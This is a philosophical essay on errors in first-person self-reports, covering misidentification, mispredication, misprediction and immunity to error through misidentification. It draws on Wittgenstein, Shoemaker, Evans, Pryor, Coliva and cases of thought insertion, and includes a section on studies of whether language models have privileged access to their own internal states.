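# Misidentification and misprediction in self-knowledge, and when to trust first-person reports

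## The ways a report about oneself can be wrong

Philosophers ordinarily use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, that is, what one is feeling, thinking, wanting or believing. People convey it in first-person reports, which can also be about their own acts, words and future behaviour. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people know themselves in a markedly different way from how they know everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides this idea into two claims, that self-knowledge is unusually secure and that people sometimes get it by a method nobody else can use on them. Philosophers call the combination privileged access. Psychologists have collected evidence against it since at least the 1970s, and more recently researchers have begun to ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, to report on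 themselves, and to check the answers.

Suppose Ruth finds an unsigned paragraph full of "may" and "in some circumstances" in a document she shares with several colleagues. She says, "I wrote that. I was being cautious because of the lawyer's email. I would write the same again." She has made four claims, about who wrote the paragraph, what she was doing, why she did it, and what she would do in future, and any of them can be wrong on its own.

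Ruth is wrong about who wrote the paragraph, since the edit history shows that her colleague Tomas composed it. The email may still have made her cautious that afternoon, in a paragraph of her own two pages later, and she may be right that she would produce these same words if someone asked her to. Her mistake is misidentification, which means getting the source wrong, where the source is the person or system that a state, act or piece of text comes from. This form of misidentification is wrongly claiming. If she had written the paragraph and said "that isn't mine", she would have been wrongly disowning it.

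If she did write the paragraph, but in a hurry and with vague wording copied from a template, then "I was being cautious" has the right subject but ascribes to her a property she did not have. This error is mispredication. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simple example. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him and says that she does, but in fact she trusts her mother. The attitude in question is clearly Kate's own, but she is wrong about what it is.

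The claim about the email can be wrong even if Ruth wrote the paragraph and wrote it cautiously. Perhaps she only opened the email the next morning. She isn't lying; she looked for something that would explain a cautious paragraph, and a lawyer's email fits. Her explanation would then be a confabulation, which is a sincere account of oneself that is made up to fit, without access to what it describes. A confabulated reason can still happen to be the real one, because the definition concerns how the account came about. Psychologists' best-known evidence that people explain themselves this way is a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their subjects as people who "misidentify" the factors that influenced them, but this is a looser use of the word, because the subjects knew whose choice they were explaining.

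Finally, a similar paragraph falls to Ruth the following month and she writes it bluntly. Her forecast has failed, and this is a misprediction.

Each claim needs different evidence. The edit history shows who wrote the paragraph, and Ruth's messages from that afternoon bear on her mood. Finding out whether the email made the difference would require knowing what she writes when no such email has come, which a single occasion cannot show. The forecast can be checked only if someone later asks her for another such paragraph.

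### Two vocabularies

The terms "misidentification" and "misprediction" come from different literatures. Philosophers usually contrast misidentification with mispredication. In *Reflections on François Recanati's 'Immunity to error through misidentification'*, Wright notes that a judgment of the form "a is F" uses one concept to pick out its subject and another to describe it, so one would expect two broad kinds of mistake. Wright's example of a mistake about the subject is a person who sees a reflection in a shop window and thinks "Gosh, I look shabby", when the reflection is somebody else's. The person is right that somebody in front of the window looks shabby, and wrong only about who it is.

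As far as the truth of the sentence goes, misidentification is a kind of mispredication, since "looks shabby" is false of the thinker, as "wrote that paragraph" is false of Ruth. The two differ in how the speaker arrived at the judgment. Ruth had excellent evidence that someone wrote the paragraph and mistook that person for herself, whereas Kate did not mistake another person's distrust for her own. Merlo, in *Three Questions About Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, takes it as a general mark of misidentification that the speaker is right that somebody has the property but wrong about who. One judgment can involve both mistakes. In Merlo's example, John sees a Paul McCartney lookalike in blue shorts that look black in the light, and concludes that McCartney is wearing black shorts. Some first-person judgments, such as "I have a headache", seem to leave no room for a mistake about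 who when they are made on their usual grounds. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

Misprediction, which is easy to confuse with mispredication, is a term from psychology. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, use "mispredict" for wrong forecasts of one's own feelings, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* also applies it to wrong predictions of how one would behave in a different mental state. In one study that Wilson and Gilbert review, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to matter a great deal, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

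This result is consistent with the students having described themselves accurately at the time. A student who said "I dread that building" presumably did dread it, but the forecast was wrong about things that had not happened yet. Wilson and Gilbert give two main causes. People picture the event and forget everything else that will be going on in their lives by then, and they fail to foresee how quickly they will explain the event to themselves, after which it affects them much less. This explaining is hard to imagine in advance because it is fast and largely unconscious. Someone could therefore know their present state completely and correctly and still forecast badly, because a forecast also needs a theory of how that state will change and what will affect it. A good forecast need not rest on any inner view, since a colleague who has watched Ruth write for ten years may predict her next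 paragraph very well.

### The wrong person and the wrong origin

Memory researchers also use the word "source", but in a wider sense. *Monitoring what is real* summarises the view that memories carry no label showing where they came from, so people infer the origin from what the memory contains. For example, a news story remembered with sound but no picture probably came from the radio. People can wrongly infer who said something, or what kind of origin a memory has, as when they mistake a memory for a new idea or an imagined event for a real one.

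Ruth types a sentence that she believes she has just thought of, but she read it a month ago in a memo by Tomas. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, which *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* describes as retrieving an old idea from memory in the belief that one has produced a new one. Ruth mistakes remembering for inventing, and she also mistakes Tomas's sentence for her own. If she had written the memo herself, she would have made only the first mistake. People can also make only the second. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* discusses experiments in which participants claimed to have performed actions that they had only watched. They were right that they were remembering an action, but wrong about who had performed it.

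When someone mistakes a memory for a new idea (cryptomnesia), the two senses coincide if the forgotten original was somebody else's, as it nearly always is in the laboratory. Brown and Murphy (1989) had students in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, and later asked each student for new examples that nobody in the group had given. The Marginalian (2014) reports that almost all the repeated answers had first come from other students. Nearly every case of cryptomnesia counted in this task is therefore a misidentification. A novelist who unknowingly reuses a phrase from her own first book makes a mispredication instead, because she is right that the phrase is hers but wrong that it is new.

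### How a language model writes

The question of whose words these are takes an unusual form with language models because of how they produce text. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. In an example from Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation*, the prompt is "Every effort moves you", the program picks a comma, and the next run starts from the same words with the comma added. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop" or the text reaches a length limit. A long answer therefore takes many runs, and after the first, each run's input includes the model's own earlier output as well as the user's question. A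 model that writes one token at a time could still plan ahead, and Anthropic (2025) raised the question of whether its model Claude does.

The model's earlier words and other people's words therefore both reach it as tokens in the input. Chat systems insert markers that show whose turn each stretch belongs to, but a developer can place text the model never produced, called prefill, inside the model's turn. Whether anything inside the model registers the difference is a question for experiments. A model asked why it wrote a paragraph can always answer by reading the paragraph, as Ruth can, and the answer may sound sensible whoever wrote the paragraph. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore does not count a model's description of its internal state as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its own previous output.

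### False, unreliable, or right by luck

A single report can be false, but unreliability is a property of the way reports are produced, and it shows only over many of them. Ruth may have an excellent memory for what she has written and still be wrong about this one paragraph. She may also have no memory of the paragraph, guess from the style, and be right.

Merlo gives an example of this last sort. Someone sees a man in a red shirt crossing the street, mistakes him for Paul McCartney, and judges that McCartney is wearing a red shirt. McCartney is wearing one somewhere else, so the judgment is true. Yet it has the same defect as an ordinary misidentification, and Merlo concludes that the characteristic failing here is a lack of knowledge, not necessarily falsity.

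Language models produce many reports of this kind. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for such systems, because its developers trained it to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls such a report accurate but ungrounded. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of some of these sentences in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but frequent in the small, selected set of example dialogues used later in training. Such a denial may well be true, but it is no evidence of its own truth, and Šekrst says the same of affirmations that come from training. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, so the counts do not carry over to those systems.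 The point about evidence applies to models of any size, because a statement that would have been the same whatever the speaker's state was cannot show what that state is.

A high accuracy figure can hide all this. Suppose Ruth wrote eighteen of the document's twenty paragraphs and Tomas wrote the other two. If Ruth claims all twenty, she is right 90% of the time but has shown no ability to tell her paragraphs from his.

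### The observer comparison

In an observer comparison, researchers compare the accuracy of a subject's self-report with that of an outsider's guess about the same facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines privileged access as being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states, so a subject's score alone, however high, can't establish it. For example, a colleague who knew only that Ruth did most of the drafting could match her score by answering "Ruth" to all twenty questions.

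In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the reading and asks whether they have a fever. The answer is correct, and the fever helped cause it, but anyone in the room could have given it. They propose that an AI system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the outsider's computation because an outsider with unlimited resources could in principle measure everything inside a model.

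They then applied the test to temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, largely regardless of the real setting. Other models judging the same sentences did no worse than the model that had written them. The models were inferring their temperature from evidence that other models could also use, and inferring it badly. This is only one task, on models that are now well behind the best, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes the evidence on privileged access in language models as mixed.

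A fair comparison requires the outsider to have the same evidence as the subject. Gilbert Ryle held that people know themselves better than others do mainly because they are always present to watch their own behaviour. On that view, Ruth would do better than a colleague who had seen less of her, even if she had no special method. The outsider need not be a person. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a task in which Llama-3.1 models predicted labels that experimenters had computed from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did as well or better, so the task did not require access to that activity.

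A system that reports on itself more accurately than an outside observer can may still not be introspecting in the strong sense. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary for such introspection but not sufficient. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and it would use information that an outsider reading the text lacks, but the system would not be representing its own state as a state. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to believe the message.

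The method also needs a record of the facts that does not come from the subject. Ruth's document has an edit history, and Song and colleagues knew the temperature because they had set it. There is no such record for a headache. A brain scan can indicate pain only because researchers first matched scans to what people said they felt. Any attempt to find out how reliable introspection is therefore has to rely partly on introspection, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alvin Goldman.

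## Philosophical arguments on whether one can mistake whose experience it is

There is no outside record against which to check the report "I have a headache", but many philosophers hold that one part of it, whose headache it is, needs no checking. The debate about why, and about which other reports share this feature, goes back to a passage in the *Blue Book*, notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated to his students in the 1930s.

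### Wittgenstein's two uses of "I"

Wittgenstein distinguished the use of "I" "as object" from its use "as subject". His examples of the use as object include "My arm is broken" and "I have a bump on my forehead". People who say such things have recognised somebody as themselves, and they may have picked the wrong person. After an accident, for instance, a man might feel a pain in his arm, see a broken arm next to him and think it is his when it is his neighbour's. Examples of the use as subject include "I think it will rain" and "I have toothache". Here the speaker hasn't recognised anybody, and Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask, "are you sure that it's you who have pains?" On his view, nothing would count as mistaking someone else's toothache for one's own, so the absence of such mistakes doesn't show that people are good at telling the two apart.

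He then compared saying "I have pain" to moaning, and suggested that neither of them makes a claim about anyone in particular. Elizabeth Anscombe went further in 1975 and argued that "I" never refers to anything. If it did, she reasoned, its referent would have to be present to the speaker at every use, even if the speaker had amnesia or was cut off from all sensation. Only an immaterial thinking self of the kind Descartes believed in would qualify. Anscombe preferred to say that "I" works like the "it" in "it's raining".

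Sydney Shoemaker wanted to keep both the observation about toothache and the idea that "I" refers to the speaker. He introduced the phrase "immune to error through misidentification" in a 1968 article. Coliva and Palmira (2024) recount in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* that he counted a statement "a is F" as open to this error if a speaker could know that some particular thing is F and go wrong only by taking that thing to be a. He held that when people ascribe mental states to themselves without inferring them from anything, their statements are immune, and that no other statements about oneself are. He also argued that people must be able to refer to themselves without recognising themselves. To recognise something as myself, I have to accept "that thing is me", which I can't understand unless I already know what "me" refers to.

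Philosophers have usually credited Wittgenstein with the idea behind Shoemaker's thesis. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that Wittgenstein held no such view. She points out that he writes only that one "can" mark the difference between the object and subject cases by saying that the object cases involve recognising a person. She reads this as a warning that anyone who marks the difference this way will want to add that the subject cases involve no such recognition, and will then start to wonder whether "I" names a hidden thing inside the body. That thought encourages solipsism, the idea that only one's own experience is real, which is Wittgenstein's target in this part of the book.

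Bill Child, a philosopher at Oxford, defends the usual reading in *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (2025). He notes that Wittgenstein goes straight on to write that there is "no question of recognizing a person" when he says he has toothache. Elsewhere in the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein normally says so when he is describing a confusion, but he doesn't here. Two pages later he grants that people use "I" as subject without recognising anyone by bodily features, and says this fact produces the illusion of a bodiless self. He therefore accepts the fact and rejects only what people wrongly infer from it. The text seems to favour Child, although Wiseman is right that most discussions take the passage out of context. Either way, whether Shoemaker's thesis is true does not depend on who thought of it first.

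### Evans's test

Shoemaker had sorted reports by whether they ascribe mental states. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), sorted them by how the speaker knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*, a judgment "a is F" depends on identification if the speaker's knowledge of it can be seen as the result of knowing both "b is F" and "a is b". Misidentification can arise only from a mistake about "a is b", so a judgment that doesn't rest on such a premise can still be false, but not because the speaker took one thing for another.

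Recanati (2012), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, sets out a mirror judgment in these terms. Someone sees a seated figure in a mirror and thinks:

1. That person's legs are crossed.
2. That person is me.
3. So my legs are crossed.

If the figure is somebody else, the second line is false and the conclusion is unsupported. The first line remains true, so the speaker can still make the weaker claim that someone's legs are crossed.

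The judgment "I have a headache" comes directly from feeling the headache. The speaker did not start from "that person has a headache" and then work out who the person was. If she later decides that it wasn't a headache, she can't fall back on the claim that someone had one, because the feeling gave her no separate reason to think so. If she concludes from her headache that she won't be able to concentrate, Recanati counts this conclusion as immune to misidentification too, since it is about the same person and involves no new identification.

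A judgment can depend on identification even if the speaker doesn't consciously reason through the steps. Coliva and Palmira treat the grounds of a judgment as whatever explains why the person made it. Someone who glances across a room and judges that Alice is reading *Infinite Jest* makes no conscious inference, but if asked why she thinks so, she would say that she saw a person reading it and that the person is Alice. Her judgment therefore depends on identifying that person as Alice.

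Not every mistake about the subject is a misidentification. In one of Wright's examples, he sees a woman in an enormous red hat and describes her as the woman with the greyhound, but the dog is a Weimaraner. His description is wrong, but his thought that she is wearing an extraordinary hat is true. If he instead takes her for his Aunt Lillian and thinks that Aunt Lillian is wearing an extraordinary hat, his thought is false because he has misidentified the woman.

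On Evans's test, the same sentence can be immune to misidentification on one occasion and open to it on another. "My legs are crossed" depends on identification when the speaker has looked in a mirror, but not when she feels how her legs are lying. Wittgenstein listed "The wind blows my hair about" among the uses of "my" as object. On Evans's test it belongs there if the speaker has seen the hair reflected in a window, but not if she feels the wind in it. Evans concluded that immunity is not peculiar to statements about the mind, and that people think of themselves, from the inside, as physical beings as much as thinking ones.

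Wright concludes, more deflatingly, that immunity need not have anything to do with self-knowledge. Judgments about particular things can't all rest on other judgments about particular things, so some must be basic, and a basic judgment contains no identification that could go wrong. "You are standing very close" is immune when the speaker can simply see it. Someone who gets the prime factors of a number wrong has miscalculated, but has not mistaken one number for another. Wright also rejects the old explanation that each mind has an unfailing power to recognise itself. The "I" in "I have a headache" is reliable because the report involves no step of identifying oneself, so its reliability doesn't show that the speaker has any special skill.

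Immunity is easy to confuse with another feature of the word "I", which is that anyone who uses it in a thought knows whom the thought is about, even when the thought is mistaken. Coliva (2016), in *Stopping points*, imagines someone who sees windblown hair in a glass window and thinks "my hair is blowing in the wind", when the hair is another person's. She is wrong about whose hair it is, but she knows she is thinking about herself, and it would make no sense for her to wonder which person she meant. Similarly, when Ruth says "I wrote that" of a paragraph that Tomas wrote, she has no doubt that she is talking about herself.

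### Right that something is so, wrong about which thing

Evans's test is whether a judgment rests on a false premise of the form "a is b". James Pryor argued in 1999 that people can be wrong about which thing has a property without relying on any such premise. He called the mistake that does rely on one *de re* misidentification, from the Latin for "about the thing". In his example, he sees a man in a blue coat carrying a gun, takes him for Sam, and concludes that Sam is carrying a gun. He knows that a particular man is armed, but he has confused that man with Sam.

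He called the other mistake which-object misidentification, and illustrated it with a skunk. He smells a skunk and sees several animals rummaging in his garden. None has a skunk's white stripes, but he believes some skunks lack them. He goes closer, sniffs, and decides that the smallest animal is a skunk. In fact there are several skunks in the garden, and the small animal isn't one of them. The smell gave him good reason to think there was a skunk in the garden, but not to think it was any particular animal. He went wrong when he first tried to settle which animal it was. He hadn't confused the animal in front of him with a skunk he already knew about, because he didn't know of any particular skunk.

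Pryor tests for immunity to this mistake by supposing that one learns something that removes one's reason for believing "a is F". If one's original grounds could still support "something is F", the judgment was not immune. For example, Pryor might judge from a smell that a small animal in the garden is a skunk. If he then learned that the smell never came from that animal, he would still have good reason to believe that there is a skunk somewhere in the garden.

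Ruth's claim to the unsigned paragraph looks like this sort of mistake. She errs in settling on an author at all, not in confusing a particular author she has in mind with herself.

Several philosophers doubt that this is a separate kind of mistake. Coliva calls the notion spurious. She argues that Pryor does rely on a false identity, "this animal is the animal responsible for the smell". In her view, the case differs from that of the man in the blue coat only because Pryor could see the man, whereas he picks out the skunk by a description. Recanati reaches a similar verdict by arguing that, because the smell came from a real skunk, there was a particular animal that Pryor had reason to think was a skunk, even though he could not yet point to it.

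McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, replies that Coliva has changed the example. There are several skunks in the garden, and nothing about the smell suggests that it comes from only one animal. Pryor therefore has no grounds for reasoning about "the animal responsible", which assumes that there is only one. This reply works well for the skunks, but McGlynn is less convincing on Wright's case, in which someone lost in a desert finds footprints, takes them for their own and concludes that they are walking in circles. McGlynn thinks that the walker infers "these are my footprints" as the best explanation, without using an identity premise. But "these are my footprints" seems to mean much the same as Coliva's premise, "I am the person who made these footprints", and McGlynn admits that his objection to her reading isn't decisive.

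Joel Smith worries that Pryor's test would leave almost nothing immune. Someone judges "I see a barn", and then hears from a reliable source that another person, who is currently looking at a barn, is causing her visual impression. She should give up "I see a barn" but can keep "someone sees a barn". If this counts as misidentification, even reports of current experience are not immune. McGlynn points out that her belief that someone sees a barn now rests only on what the informant told her, not on her visual impression. Smith had anticipated this answer. He argued that if the original grounds must support "someone sees a barn" by themselves, they must already have included a judgment about a particular person and a premise identifying that person, so this is just *de re* misidentification again. The skunk case is a counterexample to this step, since a smell can support "there is a skunk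 here" without supporting a judgment about any particular skunk.

McGlynn also proposes a simpler definition. Which-object misidentification occurs when someone has reason to believe that something is F (though not that everything is) and judges partly on that basis that a is F, but the reason does not derive from a's being F. Like Merlo, McGlynn includes judgments that are true by luck, as the judgment in Pryor's example would be if the smallest animal were a stripeless skunk that had contributed nothing to the smell. Another paper, *Which-Object Misidentification*, argues that Pryor needs a broader definition for a different reason. Pryor claims that any judgment immune to which-object misidentification is also immune to *de re* misidentification, which is hard to reconcile with treating the two kinds of misidentification as mutually exclusive.

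This dispute makes little difference to the case of Ruth's paragraph. If she claimed the paragraph because the style looked like hers, she could be right that someone wrote it and wrong about who, whether or not her reasoning contained a hidden identity premise. The dispute matters more in cases such as memory, where nobody would normally notice an identification.

### Memories and sensations that come from someone else

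Suppose Ruth remembers typing the paragraph, instead of going by its style. She remembers it from the inside, with the keys under her fingers. Could she be right that somebody typed it but wrong that it was her?

Shoemaker argued in 1970 that a person could, at least in principle, be mistaken about whose past she seems to remember. He imagined surgeons moving part of one person's brain into another person's head. If Ruth received part of Tomas's brain, she might have a vivid impression of typing a paragraph that Tomas had typed. Shoemaker called such states quasi-memories. A quasi-memory is like a memory, except that the person who has it need not be the person who originally saw or did the thing. Ordinary remembering would then be the special case in which they are the same person. He concluded that ordinary memory reports rest on an identity, "I am the person whose past produced this impression".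 This is always true in the real world, so memory reports are immune to this mistake in practice, or *de facto*. They do not have logical immunity, which is immunity in every possible situation and which "I have a headache" is supposed to have.

Evans replied that the brain operation shows only that memory reports can be false, not that they rest on a premise about identity. In his view, a person who remembers typing something does not first consider whose past the impression came from. He thought that question too sophisticated to be part of ordinary remembering, and held that she would need to consider it only if she knew her situation was abnormal. *Memory and self-consciousness* (Hamilton 2009) also defends the view that memory judgments are immune to error through misidentification.

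Pryor used his notion of which-object misidentification to side with Shoemaker. If Ruth learns that some of her apparent memories are quasi-memories, and that none of her impressions of typing the paragraph come from her own past, she loses her reason for believing "I typed it", but she can still, it seems, believe "someone typed it". So her memory could be free of any identity premise, as Evans said, and still leave her wrong about who typed it. Daniel Morgan objects that she learns that someone typed it from the news itself. McGlynn answers Smith the same way about the barn, and if that answer works there, it seems to work here. Morgan adds that before Ruth hears the news, her belief that someone typed the paragraph is, in a phrase he borrows from Evans, a "wild shot in the dark", which could be true only by luck.

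Coliva and Palmira set out Coliva's way of settling the disagreement between Evans and Shoemaker. If Ruth were asked how she knows that she typed the paragraph, she would say that she remembers doing it, and would not mention whose past the impression came from. Evans is therefore right that no identity is among her grounds. Yet she could not reasonably go on believing that she typed it if she learned that the impression came from somebody else's past. Her belief has a background presupposition that she is the person whose past the impression came from, and relative to this presupposition Shoemaker is right that she could be misidentifying someone. This account seems the most useful because it separates how Ruth reasons from what has to be true for her reasoning to work.

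Reports about the body raise the same issue. In an example of Wright's, a blindfolded man clutches a raised arm and believes it is his friend's, but it belongs to a stranger. He had evidence that someone's arm was raised and a separate, bad reason for thinking it was his friend's. Feeling that one's own arm is raised is different, because the feeling is either evidence about one's own arm or evidence of nothing. But one can imagine nerves connected to another person's limbs, just as one can imagine the brain transplant. "My legs are crossed", said on the basis of feeling, then presupposes that the feeling comes from the speaker's own body. Wright accepts that this makes such judgments vulnerable to misidentification and leaves far fewer immune judgments about oneself. Coliva and Palmira prefer to call these bodily judgments immune *de facto*.

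Coliva argues that people cannot be mistaken about whose pain or thought they are experiencing. If some strange wiring let Ruth feel a pain that began in Tomas, the pain would be hers, because feeling a pain is enough to make it one's own. Child finds the same idea in Wittgenstein, who thought it conceivable to feel pain in a tooth in another man's mouth, but not to feel the other man's toothache. The best-known challenge comes from thought insertion, in which psychiatric patients report that thoughts in their minds belong to someone else.

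### From immunity to trust

Ruth, with her transplanted memory, sincerely claims an act that was Tomas's. Evans would still call her report immune, because it did not rest on a false premise about who was who. An immune report, on his definition, can therefore credit the speaker with something another person did. People's memories of their own acts are safe from this mistake because, as things stand, nobody has part of another person's brain. If that changed, these reports would become less trustworthy even if people reasoned exactly as they do now. Only logical immunity would remain, and it covers little beyond what a person is feeling or thinking now.

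A report that is immune to misidentification can be wrong about everything except who has the property. A person who says she has toothache may really have sore gums, as Coliva and Palmira note, and McGlynn observes that someone who says "I see a barn" may be looking at a convincing façade. Suppose that Ruth describes her current moods from introspection and gets the mood wrong three times in ten, though she never mistakes another person's mood for her own. She also tells people which paragraphs she wrote by checking the edit history, which lists the wrong author once in a hundred times. Her mood reports are less accurate than her authorship reports, even though only the authorship reports are open to misidentification.

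A listener also has trouble telling which reports are immune to misidentification, because immunity depends on the grounds for a judgment and the listener usually hears only the sentence. Ruth might say "I wrote that" because she remembers typing the paragraph or because she guessed from its use of commas. The listener can ask her how she knows, but her answer is another first-person report. If grounds are whatever caused the judgment, as Coliva and Palmira hold, she may be wrong about them, just as people can be wrong about why they made a choice.

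Howell (2007), in *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity*, makes a more general case against relying on immunity. Philosophers after Evans had hoped that it could replace the older, Cartesian idea that people are infallible about their own minds. Howell's central distinction is between object security and judgment security. A judgment has object security if the speaker can't be wrong merely about which thing has the property, and judgment security if the speaker can't be wrong about the whole claim, including the property. Immunity provides only object security, whereas Cartesian infallibility would provide judgment security, so that a person who believed she was in pain would have to be in pain.

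Howell also argues that immunity does not pick out anything special about the first person. Suppose he looks into an aquarium and says, "That is a pink and gold blowfish." He could be mistaking a piranha for a blowfish. But if he turns out to be hallucinating, he can't still claim that something is a pink and gold blowfish, so his judgment is immune in the same way as a report of a headache. "That man is confused", said by someone watching a man struggle through Evans's book, is also immune, even though it is a judgment about someone else.

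One can also get immunity simply by describing the source of a judgment narrowly enough. Howell defines a faculty called "hearing with burning ears", which a person exercises when he overhears people talking, feels sure that they are talking about him, and is right. A teacher who learns in this way that a student finds him boring can't be wrong about who is boring, because the definition excludes every occasion on which he was wrong. Evans and John McDowell, who objected to quasi-memory on similar grounds, would say that this description is gerrymandered and that no such faculty exists. Howell answers that they need to explain what makes something a real faculty. Either way, a listener should be careful, because she needs to know how often the teacher is right when he overhears a remark and feels sure that it is about him, and she can't learn that from the immunity of the successful cases.

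Howell thinks that no judgments are immune on all grounds, so on his view one can't avoid these problems by considering only judgments of that kind. For example, a man could judge that he has a toothache because he sees his twin brother clutching his jaw and mistakes him for his own reflection. One might object that nobody would rely on a mirror for this, since anyone with a toothache can feel it. Howell agrees, but he thinks this supports his position because it shows that the feeling outweighs any outside evidence, which is the old idea that people have a privileged view of their own minds. He argues that this privilege explains why the toothache case seemed special, and that immunity is only a by-product of it.

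Howell's account of where object security comes from is more open to dispute. He imagines a dentist who tells a patient that she can't have toothache, because a root canal has removed the nerve, and that she must have someone else's tooth in mind. Howell says the remark is baffling because the patient can reply that she undeniably felt a pain. On his view, "I have toothache" is secure about the person because it rests on a more basic judgment, "I am having a painful sensation", which is secure as a whole. But Coliva's explanation doesn't need this basic judgment to be secure as a whole. If feeling a sensation is enough to make it one's own, the patient can't have confused herself with another sufferer, even if the pain is really an itch. Howell notes that many philosophers now think classifying a sensation always leaves room for error. If they are right, reports of pain never had the older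 kind of security either, and the patient is protected only against being wrong about whose sensation it is.

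## Case reports of people who disown their own thoughts and actions

Some patients say that thoughts in their own minds belong to somebody else. Psychiatrists call this thought insertion and associate it with schizophrenia. One patient looked out of a window and thought that the garden looked nice, but then the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a broadcaster, came into the patient's mind. "He treats my mind like a screen," the patient said. Another patient attributed the thought "Kill God" to a man called Chris, and a third believed that houses had put their ideas into her head. Salje (2016) collects these reports in *The Subjective Perspective in Introspection*. She points out that the patients say a thought isn't theirs even while it is occurring in their minds, which is a stronger claim than that someone has influenced what they think.

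The thoughts can be ordinary. One woman said that her own thoughts "might say the same thing" but did not feel the same. A man said that an inserted thought felt "pretty normal" and he wondered whether it was his. Some patients similarly believe that an outside force controls their actions.

### Having a thought and producing it

John Campbell argued in 1999 that these patients make the mistake that Shoemaker had ruled out. They are aware of a thought by introspection and right about what the thought is, but wrong about whose it is. *The Ownership of Thoughts* (Campbell, 2002) explains how this could happen by separating two things that make a thought someone's own: being able to know about it by introspection, and having produced it. Campbell compares producing a thought to signing one's name, because a signature is authentic only if the right person made it, even if others could copy it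 perfectly. Someone taking dictation still produces the sentences, even though another person decides what they say. People ordinarily have no reason to separate being aware of a thought from having produced it, because the same person does both. On Campbell's account, the patient at the window accepts that the thought is in their own mind, but denies having produced it.

Coliva holds that feeling a pain is enough to make it one's own, and she takes a similar view of thoughts. She answered Campbell twice in 2002, in *Thought insertion and immunity to error through misidentification* and *On What There Really Is to Our Notion of Ownership of a Thought*. If awareness and production were independent, she argues, a person could be introspectively aware of a thought that somebody else had produced. In multiple personality, taken literally, one personality could correctly say of a thought, "this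 is not mine, it's the other one's". Coliva denies that this is possible. She also asks why, if the patients' reports are reasonable and might even have been true, anyone should treat them as a symptom of illness rather than a mistake for a doctor to correct.

A strange experience could make a patient's belief understandable, and the belief could still be a symptom because she keeps it whatever anyone tells her, so the question about illness isn't decisive. The disagreement about whether someone can introspect a thought she did not produce matters more, but the patients' reports can't settle it, because Campbell and Coliva both accept that the patients produced these thoughts themselves.

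What patients mean by "not mine" is also uncertain. Salje lists several alternatives to Campbell's account. On one, the patient does not endorse the thought as she endorses her others, and on another, the thought does not fit with the rest of what is in her mind. If "not mine" meant only "I don't agree with it", many of these reports might be true. On most accounts, something is missing from the patient's experience, such as a sense of being the one who is doing the thinking. *Subjective Misidentification and Thought Insertion* (2017) proposes instead that the experience contains everything an ordinary thought does, plus an additional feature. Humpston, in *Privileged Access and the Agent in Thought Insertion*, discusses Young's argument that the patients' mistake is mispredication. This would be correct if, for example, a patient knew who was having the thought and was wrong only about how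 it had got there.

Ivan Hu argued in 2017 that Campbell and Coliva had both overlooked which-object misidentification, the mistake in Pryor's skunk example. Palmira sets out Hu's argument in detail in *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept*. A person can make this mistake in a denial, as when a visitor to Yellowstone has good reason to believe that some place is in the Rocky Mountains but wrongly judges that Yellowstone is not. Hu then imagines a patient who learns that her illness causes hallucinations, and so loses her reason for saying "I am not the one thinking this". She can still report the thought, and Hu stipulates that it never occurs to her that a thought might have no thinker. She therefore still has reason to believe that somebody is thinking it, and by Pryor's test she has misidentified the thinker. The immunity thesis is about all judgments of this type,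 so a single case would refute it.

Palmira replies that the news about hallucinations casts doubt on everything the patient believes about the thought through introspection, including that somebody is thinking it. The patient can keep that belief only because she also believes that every thought has a thinker. If this further belief is among her grounds, her judgment doesn't rest on introspection alone, so the thesis doesn't cover it. If it is a background presupposition, the counterexample works only on a disputed theory of justification, on which experience can justify a belief without prior justification for what the belief presupposes. Palmira thinks that a counterexample should not depend on such a theory. The point about grounds seems right, but the point about presuppositions is weaker, because Hu's patient may refute the thesis if the disputed theory is true.

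### Wrongly claiming and wrongly disowning

Salje is willing to grant that the patients misidentify someone. But immunity, on the usual definition, rules out wrongly claiming another person's thought on the basis of introspection, whereas a patient who judges "someone is thinking this, but it isn't me" is wrongly disowning a thought of her own. However many patients do this, their cases don't show that anyone has ever claimed a thought that was not theirs. Salje takes the distinction from Frédérique de Vignemont, who calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative.

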